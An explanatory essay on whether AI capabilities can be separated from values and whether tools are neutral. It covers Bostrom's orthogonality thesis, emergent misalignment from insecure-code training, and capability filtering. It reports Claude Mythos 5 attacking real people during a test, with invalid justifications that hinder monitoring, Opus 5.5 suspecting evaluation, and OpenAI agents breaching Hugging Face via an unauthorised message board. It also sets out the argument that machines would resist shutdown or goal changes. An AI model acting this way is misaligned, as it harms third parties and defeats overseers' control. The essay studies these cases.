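The agency published a revised clause on 17 June. On 20 July, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins still described it as a proposal in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Individual departments have gone ahead without it. The Department of Energy put Vought's guidance into effect in May with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

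The government is also looking beyond its own purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise that companies do this speculative and thinks the Oversight Board found a more real problem.

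Many companies that sell AI to the government didn't build the models. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected in August that most of its members only use a model or combine it with other software, and can't guarantee that it is neutral. A contractor can tell a model to give both sides of an argument, and Westwood and colleagues found that such instructions help. But the contractor didn't choose the training texts or the raters, and may not know what the model learned from them.

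## Can an AI system's capabilities be built separately from its values?

A contractor who builds a service on another company's model needs the model's abilities but may want to choose its values himself. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of separation he means. Separation *in principle* means that intelligence and goals could come in any combination, even if nobody knows how to build most of them. Separation *in training* means that developers can teach a model a skill without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Separation *in deployment* means that a company can decide which of a finished model's abilities each customer may use. Evidence about one kind often has little bearing on the others.

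### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for separation in principle in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, which *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) contrasts with goals that merely help to achieve it. The thesis takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. One of these possible agents is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

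His reason is that a search for the best plan can serve any purpose. Making a chess program try to lose instead of win takes little more than adding a minus sign, and both versions use the same ability to predict the opponent's replies.

The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also warns that some possible combinations may be hard to build. He thinks it would be easier to make a machine that counts sand than one with anything like human values.

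Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates digits of pi will both get further if nobody switches them off. Both also have a reason to stop people from changing their goals, since a machine given a new goal will do less to achieve the old one. If he is right, anyone who plans to make a machine highly capable first and correct its goals afterwards may find that it resists.

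### Would a sufficiently rational machine be good?

The orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's law, but it draws instead on his theory of motivation. Hume thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, never move people to act, because action also requires a desire. A doctor who believes that a drug prevents strokes will prescribe it only if she wants to prevent strokes or wants something else that prescribing it would bring her. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any moral facts, and still have counting grains of sand as its only goal.

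People who reject Hume's theory can object that a sufficiently rational agent would recognise moral reasons and act on them. The argument assumes that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it. If all three are true, the superintelligent sand counter would realise that people matter more than sand, and would stop counting when someone needed help. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that if moral truths motivate in this way, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

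Bostrom offers replies that don't depend on Hume. One is that a strong enough desire could outweigh the motivation that comes from moral understanding, as when someone who believes eating meat is wrong eats it anyway. Another is that an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He also suggests that a machine might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. This last reply is the least convincing, because it is hard to see how anything could plan without something like a desire.

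Bostrom uses an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how skill at planning can differ from rationality in a fuller sense. The man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. For example, he could compare every dentist in town, find the cheapest one who works without anaesthetic, and book the first free Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational and claims only that he needn't be unintelligent.

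To defeat the reply about strong desires, the objectors need the stronger premise that moral understanding overrides *every* other desire. This seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since people often do what they believe is wrong. Objectors can answer that such people don't fully understand what they are doing. But "full understanding" then seems to be a kind of goodness, and one can't assume that a machine will acquire it by getting better at prediction.

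The reply about a missing faculty also has a drawback, because defining intelligence narrowly makes Bostrom's thesis easier to defend but less surprising. He has a good reason to define it this way, since he wants to know what powerful machines might do. A machine that plans extremely well could cause great harm whether or not philosophers would call it rational. It could even predict people's moral behaviour from the outside, like the observer who can tell whom a Victorian would have called chaste. The thesis therefore holds up well as a claim about which machines are possible, but it doesn't help developers build a particular one.

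### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took language models that already behaved acceptably and trained them further on examples in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

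Models trained on secure code didn't develop the harmful attitudes, so extra training on code can't explain them. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational didn't develop them either, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The framing seems to matter. A programmer who gives a customer faulty code without a warning is careless or malicious, but a teacher who shows a class the same code is doing her job. Perhaps the models trained without the educational framing learned to act like a careless or malicious assistant, and continued to do so on other subjects.

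*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that the narrow training on insecure code mainly erodes the model's earlier safety training, rather than teaching it a bad character. A simple version of this explanation doesn't easily account for the educational examples, which should have eroded the safety training too. One could reply that only examples that conflict with the earlier training erode it, and that helping a class doesn't conflict with it. Both explanations would then make the framing decisive, and these two comparisons couldn't distinguish between them.

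Either way, the experiment is evidence against a clean separation between capabilities and values in models of this kind. A developer who meant to change only how a model writes code could also change how it treats someone who asks for advice about a quarrel. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many tasks, so a change may not stay within one subject. The two most affected models are now old, and newer ones may react differently.

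Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of capabilities and values are possible, so the experiment doesn't count against it and, if anything, provides examples of them. Betley and colleagues produced models that could program and had harmful attitudes, and training on the educational examples presumably produced models that could write the same flawed code without those attitudes.

### One model under two names

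A company can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving the finished model alone and controlling who may use it for what. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A hospital's security team with access to Mythos might therefore get help that a member of the public using Fable would not.

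This separation is real, but it is between access to a capability and the capability itself. The underlying model still has whatever tendencies its training gave it. The safeguards also involve value judgments, because someone at Anthropic has to decide which requests are too dangerous and which research counts as beneficial. The arrangement works only while the company runs the model on computers it controls.

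### Removing a skill before release

Moonshot, a Chinese company, couldn't rely on such an arrangement for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let people download the model's parameters and run it themselves. Instead, it tried to weaken the model's hacking ability before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

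Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of the model trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% and so failed twice as many. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version still gained 47.7 points, about five sixths of the 57.2 gained without the cuts.

A likely reason is that much of the skill didn't come from texts about attacks. Someone who understands locks well enough to repair them doesn't need a burglar's manual to open one, and K3.1 Pro evidently remained very good at programming after the removal. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would need a coding score for the uncut version to show whether the removal reduced the model's ordinary programming ability.

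The modest reduction may still have served Moonshot's purpose of not advancing the capabilities of freely available models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the hacking test. The released version of K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the uncut version would have.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, studied the same method in open protein models, where the worry is biological weapons. It found that filtering the training data was effective and selective, but that the effect wouldn't necessarily survive further training. The separation may be cleaner in biology if a dangerous ability there depends more on particular data than on general skill. But anyone who downloads the model and has the missing data can try to restore the ability.

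### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Safeguards and filtered data limit what a model can do for people who misuse it. Developers also want the model's own judgment to restrain it when it acts alone. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given it internet access, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off.

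Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation where nobody could come to harm. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the person and about what the test allowed. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. Even when the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

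Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends partly on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

The model may not have believed its actions were harmful while it was working, even though this looks like a case of Hume's theory of motivation, in which the model has that belief but isn't moved by it. It often reasoned, on weak grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. For example, it took signs that the person used an AI assistant as evidence that the person *was* an AI. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in between 11% and 57% of the runs where models attacked, depending on the model. So in many cases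 the judgment that the act was harmful may have been missing rather than too weak. People fail in both ways too, sometimes doing what they know is wrong and sometimes persuading themselves that it does no harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to give Mythos 5 good values may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need detailed information about that training to find out. If they are right, a developer can't learn how a model will act by asking it about moral dilemmas. Reading its reasoning may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model is harder to monitor when it gives invalid justifications for its actions, because anyone who accepts them will see nothing wrong.

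Improvements in newer models are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that they were testing its values. The result may not show how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

### Can values wait until later?

A developer could regard all these failures as unfinished engineering. Once she can make a model act reliably on any values it is given, she might leave the choice of values to philosophers or voters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides alignment, the task of making AI act on human values, into two parts. The technical part is to build values into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is to decide which values those should be. He calls the view that engineers can finish the technical part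 first and then load any values they like the "simple thesis".

Gabriel doubts that capabilities can be built separately from values, because the method of training may favour some values over others. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, since it holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. Gabriel therefore expects engineers to find it easier to align such systems with theories of this kind than with theories of rights, which hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, even for the sake of a greater total.

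Suppose a developer trains a home assistant for the ninety-year-old mother who wants to stop taking her pills. It earns 1 point for each day she takes them and loses 100 points for each lie. A lie that keeps her on the pills for a year earns 365 points, so under this scoring the assistant should tell it. If the developer raises the penalty to 1,000 points, the assistant should still lie if one lie would keep her on the pills for three years. Under any finite penalty, a large enough benefit justifies a lie, but a right not to be deceived isn't supposed to be outweighed in this way. An infinite penalty would stop the lies, but it would also stop the assistant from saying anything that had even a tiny chance of being a lie.

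The developer could instead forbid lying through a rule separate from the reward. Gabriel considers this approach perhaps the most promising, but points out that someone must first specify completely what the system may not do, and that systems tend to follow such limits only approximately. The developer could also build a system that doesn't maximise. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed *quantilizers*, agents that are indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier instead of seeking the best one.

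Part of Gabriel's 2020 case is now out of date. He wrote that some moral theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which was well beyond most systems at the time. Today's leading models can list the considerations in a moral dilemma about as fully as philosophers do, and developers can train them with written principles of many kinds. But developers still commonly adjust models towards higher scores, so his worry about rights remains. He also claimed only that the methods *may* influence which values people can build in. The AISI experiment fits that claim, because training that produced the right answers to questions about harm didn't reliably produce restraint during a long task.

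The choice of values also limits which methods will work. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses Gabriel's list of things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, preferences and well-being, and the values of their society. The data for these differ in how easy they are to collect and how reliable they are. If a woman asks an AI system for advice about her mother, the company can record in a second which of two answers she prefers. To learn whether the advice was good for her mother, it would have to follow them both for months, and it still wouldn't know what would have happened without the advice. A company that wants to promote well-being therefore needs a method that works with scarce and unreliable data. If its only method needs millions of quick comparisons, it will probably end up promoting whatever people prefer at first sight.

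Researchers still often work on only one of the two parts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that this is a convenient way to narrow a paper's scope, but argues that it obscures how the parts interact. The review also finds that research has concentrated on the technical part.

Gabriel thinks the simple thesis may still describe a worthwhile goal, a technology compatible with many different moral outlooks, though engineers would have to design for it deliberately. They would also have to decide how wide a range of values to allow. A model that could be given any values could be given a poisoner's, so a developer who wants to leave the choice to others must still rule some values out.

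## Are tools neutral, and who is responsible for what they do?

A developer who won't let customers give her model a poisoner's values accepts some responsibility for what those customers do. Many engineers would say she needn't accept any, because tools have no values and only people can use them well or badly. Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that people assert this view, called the neutrality thesis, more often than they argue for it. The mathematician Hannah Fry, for instance, says that people invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and now use it to deliver pizzas.

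### Pitt's case for neutrality

The fullest defence of neutrality comes from the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who argued in 2014 that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Miller reconstructs Pitt's main argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artifacts. They can't, so artifacts contain none.

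Pitt imagines the plans for a road bridge, with one number for the bridge's height above the road and another for the depth of the roadbed. He asks how anyone could tell that the height is a human value and the depth isn't. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help, since it consists of bricks and stones. He also asks whose values an artifact would contain, since the president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt worries, too, that people who blame machines are excusing themselves.

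Pitt allows one sense in which technology is value-laden, but considers it trivial. An engineer who adopts a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings has to decide how sure she must be that it is safe, and by Rudner's argument this depends on how bad a collapse would be. The ceiling then reflects a value judgment, but so does everything else people do on incomplete evidence. He therefore sees nothing special about technology here.

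### Low bridges and divided benches

Pitt's bridge example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artifacts can have politics. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses ordered unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses couldn't pass under them. This kept out black New Yorkers, who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Historians have disputed the story. Heyndels thinks the dispute hardly matters, because Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, and even a hypothetical bridge of this kind would refute him. But Pitt would say that the racism in the hypothetical case also lies entirely in the planner.

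Miller answers that values in an artifact are relative to a way of ranking outcomes and to a context of use. A gun floating in outer space has neither, so it is neutral. Once people can use it, one can ask whether the gun itself has a value or only its uses do. Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of his examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. But people can disagree about which justifications are reasonable. A council could say the bars help old people to stand up, and critics would then have to show that this was an excuse.

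Miller's better reply to the charge of triviality is that artifacts last. Voters can replace a planner much more easily than a subway or a bridge. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people in wheelchairs, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it again. If Winner is right about Moses, Moses's bridges went on blocking buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation.

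Heyndels also rejects the neutrality thesis, but finds some of Miller's arguments unconvincing. Miller argued that we needn't be able to find the values in a design, since one like the bench works best when nobody notices its purpose. Heyndels replies that something can be hard to notice but still possible to find. For Heyndels, Pitt's real mistake is to treat a bridge as a merely physical object. We can use physics to describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not to judge whether it is a good hammer, because that depends on its function. Researchers discover functions through ordinary empirical work. A historian might read a planner's letters, and a sociologist might find that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even though nobody intended it to.

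This shows Pitt where to look for the values a design serves, but not whether those values are good. A historian could establish that Moses wanted to exclude black bathers and that his bridges kept them out, but by Hume's law those facts alone don't entail that the bridges were unjust.

### Three tools and four accounts

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes tie values more closely to design. On their account, an artifact embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of how they designed it. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, although a murderer could use one, because nobody designed it to kill. A pacemaker that fails because of a bad design doesn't embody well-being, even if its designers meant well.

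Heyndels also counts what people mostly use an artifact for as part of its values, so those values can change after it is made. Harmful effects can count even if nobody intended them. In 2009, for example, a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a black man's.

The accounts differ most over systems that learn. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions. The managers mostly hired men, and the model learns to mark down any CV that mentions a women's football team. Nobody wanted this. Here is roughly what each account implies about this model, a gun and a speed bump:

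| | Pitt | Miller | Van de Poel and Kroes | Heyndels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Neutral. The person who fires it has the values. | Neutral in empty space. Among people, it depends on whether its function is value-laden. | An army rifle may embody killing, but a target pistol doesn't, even if someone kills with it. | It depends on what its makers wanted and what most owners do with it. |
| Speed bump | Neutral. The council values safety. | Embodies safety, since its shape has no other reasonable purpose. | Embodies safety if it makes the street safer. | Embodies safety if councils build it, and use it, to slow traffic. |
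| Hiring model | Neutral. The company is to blame. | Unclear, since the developer can say that she kept whatever predicted past decisions. | Doesn't embody sexism, but fails to embody fairness. | Goes against fairness, whatever its developers wanted. |

Van de Poel's verdict on the hiring model is defensible, even if it seems too lenient, because if artifacts embodied all their possible effects, a bread knife would embody murder. He adds that designers acquire a duty to redesign an artifact when it keeps causing harm. A developer who discovers the football penalty and leaves it in place is therefore at fault, whether or not the model embodies sexism.

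One can also argue against neutrality without deciding whether tools contain values. The philosopher David Morrow starts from the fact that technologies make some options easier and others harder. In an article for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, John Danaher discusses Morrow's example of industrial fishing equipment, which makes it easy to catch too many fish. Each fisher wants only to earn a living, which isn't wicked, but together they may wipe out the stock. Danaher objects that a fisher who understands this deserves some of the blame. Even so, the equipment changes what ordinary, fairly decent people are likely to do, and its makers can often predict how. A speed bump makes it uncomfortable to drive fast, a gun makes it easy to kill from a distance, and a hiring model makes it easy to reject thousands of people without reading their CVs. This seems the most useful sense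 in which tools aren't neutral, and Pitt could accept it without agreeing that tools contain values.

### When the tool acts

Danaher thinks the neutrality thesis is attractive partly because, for most of history, there was always a person behind a tool to take the praise or blame. He suggests that neutrality would become much less plausible if technology developed its own preferences and values and acted on them. When he wrote, he thought we were "almost there, but not quite".

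Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during the British government's cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked it to. Philosophers can dispute whether the model had preferences, but Pitt's defence of neutrality assumes that a person chooses to use the machine to commit the act, and no person chose this attack. It doesn't follow that the developer put the values behind the attack into the model. Van de Poel accepts that a system that keeps adapting can lose the values its designers gave it.

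Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that values are "embedded" in AI systems. They define a value as something people consider important, and deny that a string of ones and zeros can contain one. They argue that people attribute values to an AI system because of its effects, which come from the code together with everything around it. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which fewer women than men saw a gender-neutral advert for science and engineering jobs on a social network. The network auctioned each space to advertisers, and companies selling products would pay more to reach young women, so showing them the job advert cost more. The gap could therefore arise without any preference for men in the code.

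Technology can also change values. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and within a day it was publishing racist messages because trolls had coordinated to teach it to. Johnson and Verdicchio say this extended the word "racism" to a new kind of case. Miller gives a clearer example from Olympic sprinting, where judges once decided by eye who had won. Soon after photo-finish cameras became available, the sport required them. A judge who relied on her eyes alone would now be acting unfairly, though earlier judges who did so were not.

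Johnson and Verdicchio also challenge van de Poel's account with the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down missiles and so, on his account, embodies the value of defending Israeli lives. They ask whether Hamas would have "disembedded" that value if it found a tactic that defeats the system, since the code wouldn't have changed. Van de Poel has a reasonable answer, because he distinguishes the values a design embodies from those it achieves on a particular day. A good lock is still designed for security after a burglar invents a new pick. The job advert is a harder case for him, though the code still matters there, since the network could change its auction so that job adverts reach men and women equally. But the example shows that engineers who look only at the code won't know they have anything to fix.

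### Who decides, and when

Many people would rather divide moral responsibility, so that engineers supply the capability, clients decide what to use it for, and regulators set limits. Jeffrey's scientist follows a similar rule by reporting a probability and letting the doctor and the vet decide about the vaccine.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Engineers aren't elected, and a hospital wouldn't want its supplier's views on euthanasia built into its software. Clients usually know their own needs better than a supplier does. A regulator can hold every company to the same standard, so careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. An engineer can't foresee everything thousands of customers will do, and if she had to approve each use, she would have a great deal of power over other people's lives.

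The arrangement can also teach engineers not to ask questions. Miller quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". Speer wrote that these people had no scruples about their work because technology seemed morally neutral.

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that even if everyone means well, engineers have to settle ethical questions during design, before the client or the regulator has anything to look at. Suppose a client asks for a model that finds "the best applicants". The engineer must choose whether to predict who will stay for two years, who will get good reviews or whom the managers would have picked. She must also choose which data about each person to give the model. If the data include gaps in employment but not the reasons for them, the model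 can't distinguish someone who was caring for a dying parent from someone who had stopped looking for work. A regulator who later asks whether the model treats carers fairly may find that nobody collected the data needed to answer.

Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions *hard choices*. The options matter about equally but differ in kind, so no common measure can rank them. Neither more data nor a better optimiser will settle the matter. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people affected ways to object throughout the design, rather than choosing on their behalf, and to keep open the option of not building the system.

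Their proposal is difficult to carry out, because someone must decide who counts as affected, and a company with three thousand applicants can't consult them all about every variable. Dobbe and colleagues recognise this tension between including enough people and reaching a decision. Their objection is compatible with a division of labour, as long as the work doesn't happen strictly in order. An engineer can write down the three things "best" might mean and have the client choose one before training the model. If she picks one herself and delivers a finished model, the client may never learn that there was a choice.

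### The responsibility gap

Dividing the work can also leave nobody to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem with machines that learn the *responsibility gap*. We normally blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The developer of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do, and the user doesn't control each step. We can't sensibly blame or punish the machine itself. So a machine could do serious harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this is a reason not to use fully autonomous weapons.

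One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The owner of a savage dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but she is to blame if she leaves the gate open. Similarly, a developer who releases an agent after seeing it break rules in testing can't claim to be surprised when it breaks another. Heyndels adds that ignorance is sometimes a fault in itself, and that people who make new technologies for wide use have a great responsibility to find out what harm those technologies might do.

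Lawmakers can also require someone to pay victims without proof that she did anything wrong, as they often do with defective products. This compensates the victims, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, and some victims want to see blame established more than they want money.

In many cases, responsibility is hard to assign because so many people contributed. A manager bought the hiring model without testing it, a developer ignored the skewed data, and a recruiter never read the rejected CVs. Each can blame the others, but all three did something wrong, so there is no responsibility gap. A gap remains only where everyone took proper care and nobody could have expected that kind of harm. Such cases probably exist, as they do with new drugs, but they should become rarer as people learn which harms to expect from these systems.

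### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died. The American military was using Maven, a system from the company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) explains that Maven identifies possible targets by analysing data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

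The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists. Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in the unpublished review, who found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline reduces these four causes to one. The title of the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* also attributes the strike to Palantir's AI alone, although the article's summary lists bad intelligence and old images too.

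Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

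Pitt would probably welcome both statements. Software can work as its makers intended and still mislead people who feed it old photographs, and "overreliance" is a criticism of the people who relied on it. But Morrow's argument about costs applies here too. Erfan says the military used the system for work that had taken human analysts hours, and Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half. The figure alone doesn't prove that the checks were hasty, since fifty officers working around the clock could have spent over an hour on each target. We would need to know how many people checked the targets, what they saw, and whether they had time to ask for a newer photograph. Without those facts, even if "a human decides", we can't tell whether that person was in a position to notice a school.

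It is also unclear whether Maven protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. Something else, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes, could explain the rise. Still, Palantir now emphasises civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). If the company wants credit when its software saves civilians, it can't call that software a neutral tool when civilians die. Danaher argues more generally that if people don't deserve all the blame for what technology does, they don't deserve all the credit either.

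If the press reports are right, Minab isn't a case of the responsibility gap. People let the intelligence go out of date, cut the staff who might have caught the error, and relied too much on the system. Anyone could have foreseen that old images would sometimes lead to strikes on the wrong buildings. There has been no public account of who did what. Hudson complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and report publicly after grave harm to civilians. In a division of labour, setting such limits is the regulator's job. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reported in September that the military had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI, to verify intelligence. This could help if the AI flags old images and someone has time to check them.

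### California's suit against OpenAI

An American court may soon have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

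On that theory, it doesn't matter whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely one describes it. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined in, after communicating on a message board that nobody had authorised. Hardly anyone could have predicted that, but it was much easier to foresee that agents given a hacking task might hack something outside the test.
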